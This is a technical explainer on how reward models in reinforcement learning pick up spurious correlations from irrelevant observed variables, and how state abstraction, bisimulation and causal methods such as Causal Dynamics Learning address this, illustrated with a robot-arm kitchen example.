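# Spurious correlations in reward models trained on full observations

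## Reward models, full observations and irrelevant variables

A reward model, or reward predictor, is a function learned from data that estimates how good a situation is for an agent with a task. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Some agents plan with a reward model by predicting the reward each course of action would bring. In other systems, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers fit a reward model to people's judgements. In both cases, the model usually receives everything the agent observes, including much that is irrelevant to the task. It can then depend on details that happened to accompany reward in the training data, a link known as a spurious correlation. One remedy is state abstraction, which gives the model a reduced description of the situation. How well this works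 depends on which details are removed, and different definitions of "irrelevant" lead to removing different details.

### A robot, a cup and a reward

For example, a robot arm in a kitchen might have the task of putting a cup on a tray when somebody wants it. The arm observes four variables: the position of the cup, the position of an obstacle (a heavy pan), a lamp that lights up when somebody wants the cup, and a wall clock. People sometimes move the pan, but the arm is too weak to move it.

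The four readings together are the robot's full observation. They also form a factored state because they come as a list of separate variables. A camera would provide much the same information, but in the form of thousands of unlabeled pixels.

At each step the robot takes an action, such as moving the gripper to the left. The kitchen then enters a new state, and the robot receives a numerical reward. The reward is 1 for every step in which the cup stands on the tray while the lamp is lit, and 0 otherwise. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state,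 without any earlier history.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares the learning process to training a dog with treats, and notes that the agent is never told explicitly what the best policy is. It has to work that out from the rewards and transitions, which is what planning means here. The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. Reward and return depend on different variables, as the pan example will show, though they are easy to confuse.

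In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict transitions and rewards, then plans or trains with those predictions. The robot simulates several possible movements, predicts where each would leave the cup, scores the outcomes with its reward model and carries out the movement with the highest score. An error in the reward model can therefore directly affect which action the robot chooses.

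### Two ways to train a reward model

When the environment supplies rewards, the reward model is trained by ordinary regression. The agent stores the states s it visited, the actions a it took and the rewards r it received, and adjusts its estimate R̂ to minimize the sum of the squared errors (R̂(s, a) − r)². Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) fit a reward model this way in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, but their model receives a learned, reduced representation of the observation instead of the observation itself.

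Where there is no reward to record, people have to provide the information. In the most common arrangement a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, giving totals R̂₁ and R̂₂, and converts them into a probability that the person prefers the first:

exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂))

A lead of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Developers can also start from demonstrations and search for a reward function that scores the demonstrated behaviour above the alternatives.

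Regression data give a number for every step, whereas a comparison gives only one choice between two whole clips, so comparisons constrain the reward much less. Neither kind of data shows which variable the reward came from, and the model receives the lamp and the clock in the same way. In a dense model, every output may depend on every input, so the structure allows the model to use both.

### What "irrelevant" can mean

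A variable is controllable if the robot's actions can change it, directly or through other variables. It is action-irrelevant if actions cannot change it and it does not influence how actions affect the controllable variables. It is reward-relevant if the true reward depends on it directly. It is task-irrelevant, or a distractor, if it does not affect the reward, either directly or through later states.

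| Variable | Controllable | Action-irrelevant | Reward-relevant | Task-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup position | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pan position | No | No, it can block the arm | No | No, it affects where the cup can go |
| Lamp | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wall clock | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reward depends on the lamp, but the robot cannot switch it on, and the lamp has no effect on how the arm or the cup moves. A method that keeps only the variables involved in the effects of actions will therefore discard the lamp, along with the clock. The reward model then receives identical descriptions of a cup on the tray, some with reward 1 and some with reward 0. If the lamp is lit in three out of ten such steps, squared-error training pushes the prediction towards 0.3, although the true reward is always 0 or 1.

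The pan is the opposite case. A reward model could ignore it completely, since the current reward depends only on the cup and the lamp, but a planner could not, because the pan affects whether a given movement gets the cup to the tray. Being controllable doesn't make a variable relevant either. A tea towel that the arm can push around the counter would still be a distractor.

### Bisimulation

State abstraction needs a criterion for when two states may safely count as one. The strictest in common use is bisimulation, which groups states that give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. The form that Zhang and colleagues use comes from a 2003 paper by Givan, Dean and Greig. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if, for any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group and for every action a,

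R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G

where P(G | s, a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in G. The second condition does not require the two states to lead to identical successors, only to the same groups of successors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a dishwashing robot, for which new wallpaper changes nothing that matters. In the cup kitchen the clock plays the part of the wallpaper. Suppose the cup can be in ten places and the pan in five. With the lamp on or off that makes 100 combinations, and a twelve-hour clock that shows minutes multiplies them to 72,000. Merging all states that differ only in the time brings the number back to 100 without violating either condition. If one merged states that differ in the lamp, the reward condition would fail. Merging states that differ in the pan would break the transition condition.

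The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Fox and Whitt with the groundwork on how much value an agent loses when it merges states. Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1989, in work on testing processes. In planning work that began to appear in 1994, Dearden and Boutilier removed variables with a negligible effect on value and solved the smaller problem that remained (*Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*). Their basic algorithm keeps every variable that can influence one already judged relevant, and the same rule appeared 26 years later as a theorem about causes.

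Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, then gave an algorithm for finding the coarsest grouping of this kind. They relate the underlying property to two earlier ones, the lumpability of Markov chains and the substitution property of finite automata. The algorithm first groups states with equal rewards. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in their probability of reaching another group under some action, until no such group remains.

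In the cup kitchen, the starting groups would be "cup on the tray and lamp lit", with reward 1, and everything else, with reward 0. States with the cup one movement away from the tray soon split off from states with the cup in the far corner, because they are more likely to reach the rewarded group. States with the pan in the way also split off from states with a clear path, but the clock never causes a split. Dean and Givan proved that an exact solution of the reduced problem gives an exact solution of the original.

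Their small example shows that this is more precise than removing whole variables. It has three true-or-false variables, A, B and C, and gives a reward of 1 when A is true. A's next value depends on A and B, and C's depends on B and C. The eight states form three groups: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false. C can be ignored everywhere because it influences neither A nor B, although B influences it. B matters only when A is false. Removing whole variables would leave four groups, because B would have to be kept even when A is true.

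The method requires a complete and correct model of the transitions. Dean and Givan showed that, in factored problems, finding the coarsest grouping in their most general notation is NP-hard. The method also requires exact equality, so even a tiny difference in probability keeps two states in separate groups. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) describes earlier work that relaxed the definition by grouping states whose rewards and transitions lie within some margin ε of each other. Bisimulation also compares states action by action. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, points out that grouping states alone misses cases in which differently labelled actions serve the same function in different contexts. A kitchen and its mirror image would count as different, because "left" in one does what "right" does in the other. Still,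 *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) calls bisimulation a "definitive framework for state abstraction", and current deep-learning systems learn either the relation itself or a graded distance based on it.

### Weaker kinds of abstraction

An agent may not need to preserve every reward to act well. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, proposed calling a variable policy-irrelevant if some optimal policy chooses the same action whatever the variable's value. They wanted a condition that an agent could test from experience, without a model of the environment.

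By this standard, even the lamp can be irrelevant. An unwanted cup on the tray doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so an optimal policy is to put the cup there at once and leave it. That policy doesn't depend on the lamp, although the reward does at every step. If the robot lost a point for each step an unwanted cup was on the tray, the optimal policy would depend on the lamp.

Jong and Stone tested the idea in a simulated taxi problem with 500 states. They ran a standard learning algorithm 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and applied statistical tests to the action values it had learned. The tests correctly marked the passenger's destination as irrelevant while the passenger was still waiting, and as relevant almost everywhere once the passenger was in the taxi. So a variable can be irrelevant in one part of the state space and relevant in another. Its relevance can also depend on the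 other variables in the description. Jong and Stone note that if an essential variable appears twice, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but removing both loses essential information. A second lamp wired to the first would be such a copy.

Jong and Stone use a four-state problem to show that removing policy-irrelevant variables can prevent an agent from learning the optimal policy, even when the remaining variables are enough to express it. In their problem, one action gives a larger immediate reward, while the other leads to a better state for the next step. An optimal policy can ignore the variable that separates the better state from the worse one. But a learner that merges the two states cannot detect that they differ in value, so it settles on the immediate reward. Their solution was to apply the abstraction only inside optional sub-policies, which the agent learns to avoid where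 they do harm. In a later talk, Stone (2023) presented this work and a 2022 method based on causal dynamics as two ways to decide which variables to ignore and when.

Li, Walsh and Littman brought such proposals into a single scheme in 2006. As Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise it, an abstraction may preserve one of five things:

- the one-step model, meaning rewards and transitions (this is bisimulation)
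- the value of every action under every policy
- the value of every action under the optimal policy
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

Planning in the reduced problem gives an optimal policy for the original in every case except the last, where it can fail. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, converges to an optimal policy with any of the first three abstractions. When the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, Q-learning may not converge, but the policy derived from its values is still optimal.

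These guarantees are not enough for a reward model. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with two coordinates, a counter and a colour, in which the colour-changing action has a larger penalty the higher the current colour. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action keeps the coordinates and the colour. If an abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, it drops the colour, and planning still works perfectly. But a reward model trained on that abstraction could not predict the penalty for changing colour. Only bisimulation, the first of the five kinds, preserves rewards by definition, which is a good reason to judge reward models against it rather than a looser standard.

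### The causal-ancestor theorem

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts from a known model. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues asked which variables form a bisimulation in terms of cause and effect, and whether one set of variables could work for a whole family of environments. Their family is a block MDP, in which the underlying states, dynamics and reward stay the same across environments while the appearance of the observations varies.

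The reward's causal ancestors are the variables on which the reward directly depends and, recursively, every variable that influences the next value of a causal ancestor. Under the theorem's assumptions, a description that keeps exactly these variables is a bisimulation in every environment of the family.

For the robot, the starting set is the cup and the lamp. The cup's next position depends on its present position and on the pan, so the procedure adds the pan. The pan and the lamp depend only on their own previous values, so the procedure stops there and leaves out the clock. If the lamp were wired to a timer in the clock, the clock would also be an ancestor and would have to be included.

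The proof follows the two conditions of the definition. Two states that agree on every variable in the set agree on the direct causes of the reward, so their rewards match. The set also contains every variable that influences its members, so the members' next values depend only on variables in the set. The probabilities of the remaining variables add up to 1, so they drop out of the sum.

Ancestors are included because they help predict the return, even when the reward doesn't depend on them directly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires both velocities. In the robot example, the pan plays the same role as the velocities. Even a perfect bisimulation therefore keeps a variable that the reward model doesn't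 need. A reward model that reads the cup, the pan and the lamp can't learn a correlation with the clock, but it could still learn a chance association between the pan and the reward.

The theorem rests on three assumptions, any of which could fail in a real kitchen. The first is that each observation determines the underlying state, which would not hold if an open cupboard door hid a pan. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) had handled that situation by grouping whole histories of observations and actions. The second is that, given the present observation, the variables take their new values independently of one another. Lyle gives the example of two variables set by the same coin flip at every step, which satisfies the Markov property but not this assumption. A power cut that turned off the kitchen lamp and stopped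 the clock at the same moment would also violate it.

The last assumption is that each environment arises from an intervention on a single variable, either fixing its value or changing its distribution. The paper's appendix adds that this variable cannot be an ancestor of the reward. For example, a new kitchen may have a clock that runs fast, but not a pan that people move around differently, because that would change the dynamics the environments are supposed to share.

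To find the right set of variables in linear problems, the 2020 paper uses invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that looks for variables whose relation to a target stays the same across environments. The search starts with the reward as the target, then treats each variable it finds as a new target. In a small test with three variables and three training environments, the method kept the two that mattered and discarded the third, which was a noisy, delayed copy of one of them. A linear predictor using the selected pair had no generalisation error when the experimenters forced the third variable to new values, while the error of a predictor fitted to all three could grow without limit. The search time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method would be impractical for camera images.

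Finding the set also requires enough variety in the training environments. Lyle observes that larger sets containing the ancestors can also qualify in any single environment, but only the ancestors are sure to work across the whole family. Suppose the clocks in all the training kitchens had stopped at three. Cup, pan, lamp and clock together would then satisfy both conditions of a bisimulation in every kitchen, and no amount of data from those kitchens could show that the clock was superfluous. That would require data from a kitchen where the clock was running.

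## How a reward model comes to depend on an irrelevant variable, and what it costs

A reward model can come to depend on the kitchen clock in three ways. In a small sample, the clock may line up with the reward by chance, which more data of the same kind would fix. The way people or robots gather the data can also link the two, and more data from the same source will then contain the same link. Finally, if the clocks in all the training kitchens had stopped at three, the data would not determine what the model predicts at any other time. The last two problems need different data, or a model that never receives the clock as input.

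### Chance correlations in small samples

Linear regression has an exact formula for expected error, so we can use it to calculate how much error irrelevant inputs add. Suppose a model receives p independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward equals one of these inputs plus random noise with variance 1, and the other inputs are unrelated to it. Least squares estimates one weight for each input from n samples. The correct weight for an irrelevant input is 0, but the estimate is almost never exactly 0, because the noise in a finite sample correlates slightly with every input. With 50 samples, the correlation between the noise and an irrelevant input is typically about 0.14 in size, and the largest of 20 such correlations is usually around 0.3.

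The excess error is the expected squared error on new data beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. For n greater than p + 1, it is

p / (n − p − 1)

For a given set of training inputs X, the errors in the estimated weights have covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaged over all possible training sets, this matrix equals the identity matrix divided by n − p − 1. Each of the p weights therefore contributes 1/(n − p − 1) to the error, for a total of p/(n − p − 1). This is a classical result, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give a short proof in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. If the inputs have a different covariance matrix when the model is in use, the p in the numerator becomes the trace of that matrix, which is the sum of the inputs' variances.

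| Training samples | Irrelevant inputs in use | Excess error, relevant input only | Excess error, 20 irrelevant inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | As in training | 1/48 = 0.02 | 21/28 = 0.75 |
| 500 | As in training | 1/498 = 0.002 | 21/478 = 0.04 |
| 500 | Ten times wider | 1/498 = 0.002 | 2001/478 = 4.2 |

A model that ignored every input and always predicted the average reward would have an excess error of 1, and with 50 samples the full model is only slightly better. Part of the full model's error would not show up on the inputs it was trained on, where the excess error is at most p/n, or 0.42 here, according to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019).

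With 500 samples, the model still puts weight on the irrelevant inputs, but a typical irrelevant weight is only about 0.05, and a developer who checked the model on held-out data would find almost nothing wrong. When the irrelevant inputs vary ten times as widely, each has a variance of 100 and the trace rises to 1 + 20 × 100 = 2001. The model then does four times worse than one that ignores every input, while the reduced model's error doesn't change.

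A change in the average of the inputs raises the error in a similar way. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, give a large-sample formula that doesn't require normally distributed training inputs. The error in this formula grows with the spread of the new inputs relative to the old ones, and with the squared distance between their averages. Moving the average of each of the 20 irrelevant inputs by ten standard deviations would therefore add about 20 × 100/500 = 4 to the error. The error may be larger with real inputs, because Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations that the exact formulas understate it when samples are small and extreme input values are common.

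Removing inputs adds error if some of them affect the reward. Suppose the 20 discarded inputs together account for a small part of the reward, with variance 0.1. Sudjianto and Burakov derive the sample size below which the reduced model has the lower error, which in this example is 22 + 20/0.1 = 222. With 50 samples, the reduced model's excess error is 0.12 and the full model's is 0.75. With 500 samples, they are 0.10 and 0.04. A survey by Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, describes the same trade-off, in which abstraction helps most when data are scarce, but the full model outperforms an imperfect abstraction given enough data.

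### Correlations that more data does not remove

An agent can create a spurious correlation through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid from a fixed start to a goal worth +1, and receives a penalty of 0.1 for stepping on certain cells. It observes its location and the number of steps taken. While it moves at random, only the location predicts the reward. Once it always follows the same route, the step count determines its location and so predicts the reward just as well. Collecting more data from that route would not weaken the correlation.

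Their definition compares the reward associated with a reduced description of the state under the agent's current policy to the reward associated with the same description when an experimenter sets its variables by hand. The experimenter allows every underlying state that fits the description, including states the policy never visits. If either the rewards or the corresponding transition probabilities differ, the policy has confounded the description.

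Suau and colleagues tested the effect in a small maze with two goals. A green or purple signal at the start shows which goal gives a reward of +1 and which gives -1. The agent sees the signal only there, but it can remember past observations. An agent that always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals which one it saw. To break this link between path and signal, they added ice that slid the agent from one path to the other. They trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's data. During training, the agents' scores on the icy maze rose, then fell once the agents consistently took the same path for each signal.

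DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept solving the icy maze when the store held 100,000 steps. With 10,000 steps its performance declined too, unless it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another task, where the agent had to collect a key and open a door. More varied behaviour in the data helped. Neither algorithm trains a reward model, so the experiments show the effect only on policies, although the definition also applies to reward prediction.

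The link can also come from a cause nobody recorded. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. Brightness and traffic density don't affect each other, but daily human routines connect them. Formally, a hidden variable influences several parts of the next state at once, while the reward depends only on the observed state and action. This can mislead a reward model, because if the reward depends on traffic, brightness will correlate with the reward until a festival fills the streets at night. The causal-ancestor theorem's independence assumption excludes this case.

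Sometimes the people collecting the data introduce the spurious correlation. If a technician demonstrates successful deliveries in the morning and records the failures after lunch, the time of day will predict the reward in every batch.

Whether a model uses such a link depends partly on how developers train it. Imagine a second lamp in the kitchen, wired to the first so that their readings x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and a reward equal to x₁. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared weights, chooses between them. If the readings have variance 1, it minimises

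(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

and the solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ). For a small penalty, the real cause and its copy each get a weight of about one half, since splitting a weight equally gives the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent without any penalty also ends there if both weights start out equal, because every update changes them by the same amount. An unlimited supply of the same data would give the same answer. If somebody then rewires the second lamp so that it varies independently, the prediction (x₁ + x₂)/2 has an expected squared error of 0.5, half the variance of the reward itself.

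The problem is milder when the copy is imperfect. If the two readings have a correlation of 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1, ridge regression on unlimited data gives the cause a weight of 0.725 and the copy 0.225, whereas plain least squares would give 1 and 0. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They replace the part of the input that matters with an unrelated draw, keep the spurious part, and measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Averaged over the noise, this covariance is zero for plain least squares but generally not with a ridge penalty.

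Bombari and Mondelli's second result is that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where a larger penalty means more spurious dependence. Developers who tune the penalty on held-out data of the same kind will therefore accept some of that dependence in return for less noise. Unless the copy is exact, more data allows a smaller penalty and the problem fades. They also show that a simple kind of oversized network, with random fixed features, behaves like linear regression with a penalty built in, so leaving out an explicit penalty doesn't prevent the dependence.

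All this assumes that the inputs include the real cause. Suppose an abstraction removes the lamp that signals a request for the cup, and people mostly want the cup at breakfast. The clock is then the best remaining predictor of whether they want it, and even plain least squares will use it. An abstraction that removes too much can create a spurious dependence that would not have arisen with the full observation.

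### Values that never occurred in training

In the stopped-clock example, suppose the clock input is measured in hours from three o'clock, so it is 0 in every training sample. When a linear model is trained by gradient descent, each update to a weight is proportional to the value of its input, so the clock's weight keeps its random initial value. If that value is 0.2, the model is perfect in every training kitchen but off by 1.2 when the clock reads nine.

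Ridge regression would set this weight to exactly 0, because the penalty shrinks it and a nonzero value wouldn't improve the fit to the data. The penalty therefore spreads weight onto a copy of an input but removes it from an input that never varies. In a deep neural network, the penalty gives no such guarantee about the output at nine o'clock. The error of 4.2 above could be calculated because a linear model continues in a straight line outside the range of its training inputs, whereas a network can do almost anything there.

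No training method can solve this in general. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) notes that if inputs in use can differ from training inputs without restriction, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the correct weights, even with unlimited data. A common extra assumption restricts the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is in use than in training. If a clock showed the same time throughout training, that ratio is infinite for inputs showing any other time.

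### What the error does to a plan

A wrong prediction matters to a robot only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an error e(u) that depends only on the clock reading u. The predicted return of a plan is then

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ γᵗ e(uₜ)

The arm's movements don't affect the clock, so the second sum is the same for every plan and cancels when the planner compares plans. An error of 5 on every step would make the reward model score badly in a test of its predictions, but the robot would choose the same movements as it would with a perfect model.

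The errors cancel only if all plans cover the same number of steps and the planner uses the same forecast of the uncontrollable variable for each. If the robot can end an episode early, overestimating the reward by 0.1 per step adds 9 more to the predicted return of a 100-step plan than to that of a 10-step plan, ignoring discounting. If the planner simulates a different random sequence for each plan, the errors differ by chance. A system that learns long-run values from the predicted rewards also has to learn the irrelevant fluctuations, which can slow its learning.

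An uncontrollable variable also does harm when it interacts with something the robot controls. Suppose that moving the cup carries an energy penalty of 0.3 and a cup on the tray is worth 1, but the model has learned from a few unlucky evenings that it is worth only 0.2 after dark. The robot will deliver the cup by day but leave it on the counter at night, because 0.2 is less than the penalty. The lamp does interact with the cup, since the true reward requires both, so leaving the lamp out of the model can change the best plan when moving the cup carries a penalty. An ordinary neural network is not constrained to keep the clock's effect separate from the cup's, so there is no reason to expect its errors to be purely additive.

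Errors are more dangerous in variables that are both irrelevant and controllable, such as the position of the tea towel. Suppose the towel moved by only two or three centimetres in the training data, and the model gave it a weight of 0.05 per centimetre by chance. The effect on those data is at most 0.15 and easy to miss. But a planner searches for whatever raises the predicted reward, and pushing the towel 40 centimetres along the counter adds 2 to that reward per step, twice what the cup can add. This also creates the conditions in the last row of the table, where an irrelevant input varies far more widely than it did in training.

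Searching through many plans makes the problem worse. If 1,000 plans were equally good and their predicted scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest predicted score would be about 1.6 too high on average. Average prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how much a reward model will harm a planner. A small error about the towel can control the robot's behaviour even though a large error about the clock may have no effect.

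### An early test on a simulated humanoid

In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether irrelevant inputs interfere with a dynamics model, which predicts the next state instead of the reward. They trained models to predict one number, the position of the left knee of Humanoid, a simulated human figure. One version received the whole observation and the action. For another, they removed the positions and velocities of the left shoulder and elbow joints from the input, because they judged these to be unrelated to the knee.

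In an experiment with ten random seeds, the model with fewer inputs had the lower test error for both three-step and five-step predictions. Removing the left hip and knee readings instead gave the highest error. (The plot's caption labels the better curve with the appendix's name for this harmful version, but the text is clear about which one did better.) Extra inputs can therefore hurt a learned model even in a standard task without added distractors, though the experiment doesn't show whether the harmful correlations came from chance or from the way the figure moved during data collection.

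The proposed method does not need a list of irrelevant variables. It trains two dynamics models from different random starting points and on different samples, so they learn different accidental correlations. It penalizes them for disagreeing about the pattern of predictions for one randomly chosen variable at a time. On Humanoid, this reduced prediction error most when the model had been trained on about 200,000 to 500,000 samples. The advantage disappeared as data accumulated, as one would expect if the method mainly removed chance correlations.

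Results for behaviour were mixed. In one set of tasks, after 200,000 steps, the average score for Ant, a four-legged figure, rose from 3,977 to 4,521, while the score for Walker fell from −242 to −768, with wide margins of error. The full procedure also trains a reward model, but the penalty applies only to the dynamics model, and the experiments measure only dynamics error and final behaviour. The experiments are evidence that irrelevant inputs harm learned models, but they don't show how much those inputs harm a reward model.

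### How abstraction makes samples dependent

A reduced description also changes the statistics of the data an agent collects. Most guarantees for model-based learning assume that each time the agent takes a given action in a given state, the next state is drawn independently from the same distribution. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail when the agent sees only groups of states.

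Their counterexample has four states and a single action. States 1 and 2 form group A, state 3 is group B and state 4 is group C. From state 1 the agent moves to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to C. From state 2 these probabilities are swapped. B always leads to state 1, and C always leads to state 2. The agent starts in state 1 but sees only "A".

The first move out of A goes to B with probability 0.6. The second goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Both moves go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B puts the agent back in state 1, where B is again the more likely outcome. If the moves were independent, this probability would be 0.6 × 0.52, or about 0.31, so the outcome of one sample helps predict the next.

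The same can happen to a reward model. If an abstraction leaves out the lamp, and the lamp stays lit for an hour at a time, the rewards for a cup on the tray come in long runs of ones and zeros. A hundred consecutive samples may then give little more information about the average reward than one or two would.

Starre and colleagues repair the guarantee with a martingale inequality, a bound on accumulated errors that requires only that each error average zero given everything that came before. For the same number of states, their bound needs about four times as many samples as the standard one. An abstraction can easily make up for that, since the number of samples also grows with the number of states, and the kitchen has 100 groups in place of 72,000 states. They apply the result to R-MAX, a standard algorithm that explores by assuming that unfamiliar actions bring high rewards. R-MAX then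 comes close to the best achievable return in a number of steps that depends on the number of groups, but with an extra loss of up to 3g, where

g = T·η_R + ½T(T − 1)·η_T·N

Here T is the planning horizon, N is the number of groups, and η_R and η_T are the largest differences in reward and in transition probability between states in the same group. With a horizon of 10 and 100 groups, a reward difference of 0.01 adds 0.1 to g, while a transition difference of 0.001 adds 4.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ten steps can earn at most 10, and a guarantee that allows a loss of 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 is uninformative. With an exact bisimulation, both differences are 0, and the extra loss and the dependence between samples disappear.

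Abstraction can do better in practice than such worst-case bounds suggest. In *Lost in abstraction*, Starre (2025) experimented on problems where the agent cannot observe the full state, and found that planning with a reduced model could improve performance even with the same number of simulations, because the reduced model pools samples that the full model keeps separate.

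## A robot arm with moving markers: Causal Dynamics Learning (2022)

A reward model cannot learn a correlation with a variable it never receives. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) use this to argue that a reward predictor trained on a reduced state needs less data and is less vulnerable to spurious correlations with action-irrelevant variables. Their method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), learns which variables affect which others and drops those unrelated to the robot's actions.

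CDL chooses which variables to drop without using any reward. A bisimulation for a robot that has to open door A leaves out door B, so the robot needs a new abstraction to open door B. CDL keeps everything the robot can influence, so the same abstraction serves many tasks, but it also keeps variables a particular task doesn't need.

### Testing one dependency at a time

For every pair of variables i and j, CDL tests whether the current value of i directly affects the next value of j. It compares two predictions of j's next value. One uses the action and all the current variables, and the other uses everything except i. The average difference between them is the conditional mutual information (CMI):

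CMI(i, j) = E[ log p(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

Here s′ⱼ is the next value of j, and E is the average over observed transitions. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (2024) rewrites this as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without i. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If i adds no information, the CMI is 0. If the CMI reaches a threshold ε, CDL adds an edge from i to j in its causal graph.

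The thresholds are small. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 0.02 and 0.002 for the same test in two of the same environments. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a CMI of 0.02 means that leaving out the variable increases their variance by about 4%, and a CMI of 0.002 means an increase of 0.4%.

Because the CMI is an average, the test can miss effects that are strong but rare. Suppose the pan in the cup kitchen blocks the arm in one step out of 1,000, and knowing the pan's position raises the log-probability of the correct prediction by 1 in that step. The CMI is then only 0.001, so with a threshold of 0.002, CDL would miss the pan's effect.

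A variable can also improve a prediction without being a cause, just as a weather forecast helps predict rain without producing it. In *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, a talk looking back on this work, Wang (2026) calls usefulness for prediction Granger causality and notes that identifying true causes requires further assumptions. Like the causal-ancestor theorem, CDL assumes that the agent observes the full state and that variables take their next values independently of one another. It also assumes that the Markov property holds, that every variable affects its own next value, and that variables don't affect each other within a single time step.

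A dependence then implies a direct effect, which the paper proves by contradiction. Suppose i doesn't affect j but still helps predict it when all the other current variables are known. Some hidden factor must then influence both. This factor can't persist from one step to the next, or the observed state would be incomplete. But i's current value depends on both its own previous value and the hidden factor, so knowing both values of i gives information about the factor, and therefore about j. The previous state would then help predict the next one even given the current state, which violates the Markov property.

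The converse, that the test detects every direct effect, requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to be invisible in the data. Redundant variables can violate this assumption. If the state lists both the arm's joint angles and the gripper position they determine, each may seem unnecessary given the other, as with the two lamps wired together.

### One network for each predicted variable

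Comparing predictions for every pair would require about d² models for d variables, or 529 for the robot arm's 23 variables. CDL uses only d networks, one for each variable. The network for variable j converts the action and the current value of each variable into separate lists of numbers, called features. It then takes the largest value at each position across these lists and predicts j's next value from those maximums. To leave out variable i, CDL sets all of i's features to minus infinity, so they can never be the largest.

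In each training step, the network learns to predict j both from all the inputs and from all but one, chosen at random. Every tenth step, it also learns to predict j from only the inputs that are causes of j in the current graph. CDL estimates the CMI on held-out data, because a model that has overfitted to an input can appear to benefit from it on the training data.

The data also need to contain the effects that CDL is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore train a separate exploration policy for the arm, which is rewarded wherever the prediction from all inputs is more accurate than the prediction from the current graph, since the graph is probably missing an edge there. With this policy, 90.2% of the graph was correct, compared with 89.1% for random choices among skills such as grasping and pushing, and 88.9% for a policy that sought large prediction errors. That last policy kept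 moving the same cube, because a moving cube is hard to predict, and rarely touched the other objects.

### From the graph to a plan

CDL uses the finished graph to sort the variables. It keeps the controllable variables and any uncontrollable ones that influence them, such as the pan. Wang and colleagues call this second group action-relevant. CDL drops the rest as action-irrelevant.

The reward predictor is a small neural network that takes as input the variables CDL has kept, the action and, where the task has one, a goal such as a target position. Training minimises the absolute difference between predicted and observed reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* that the network is dense, so it can still depend on any of these variables. CDL also can't handle a reward that depends on a dropped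 variable, for example when opening a door earns a point only at one o'clock, but Wang and colleagues assumed in 2022 that such tasks are fairly uncommon.

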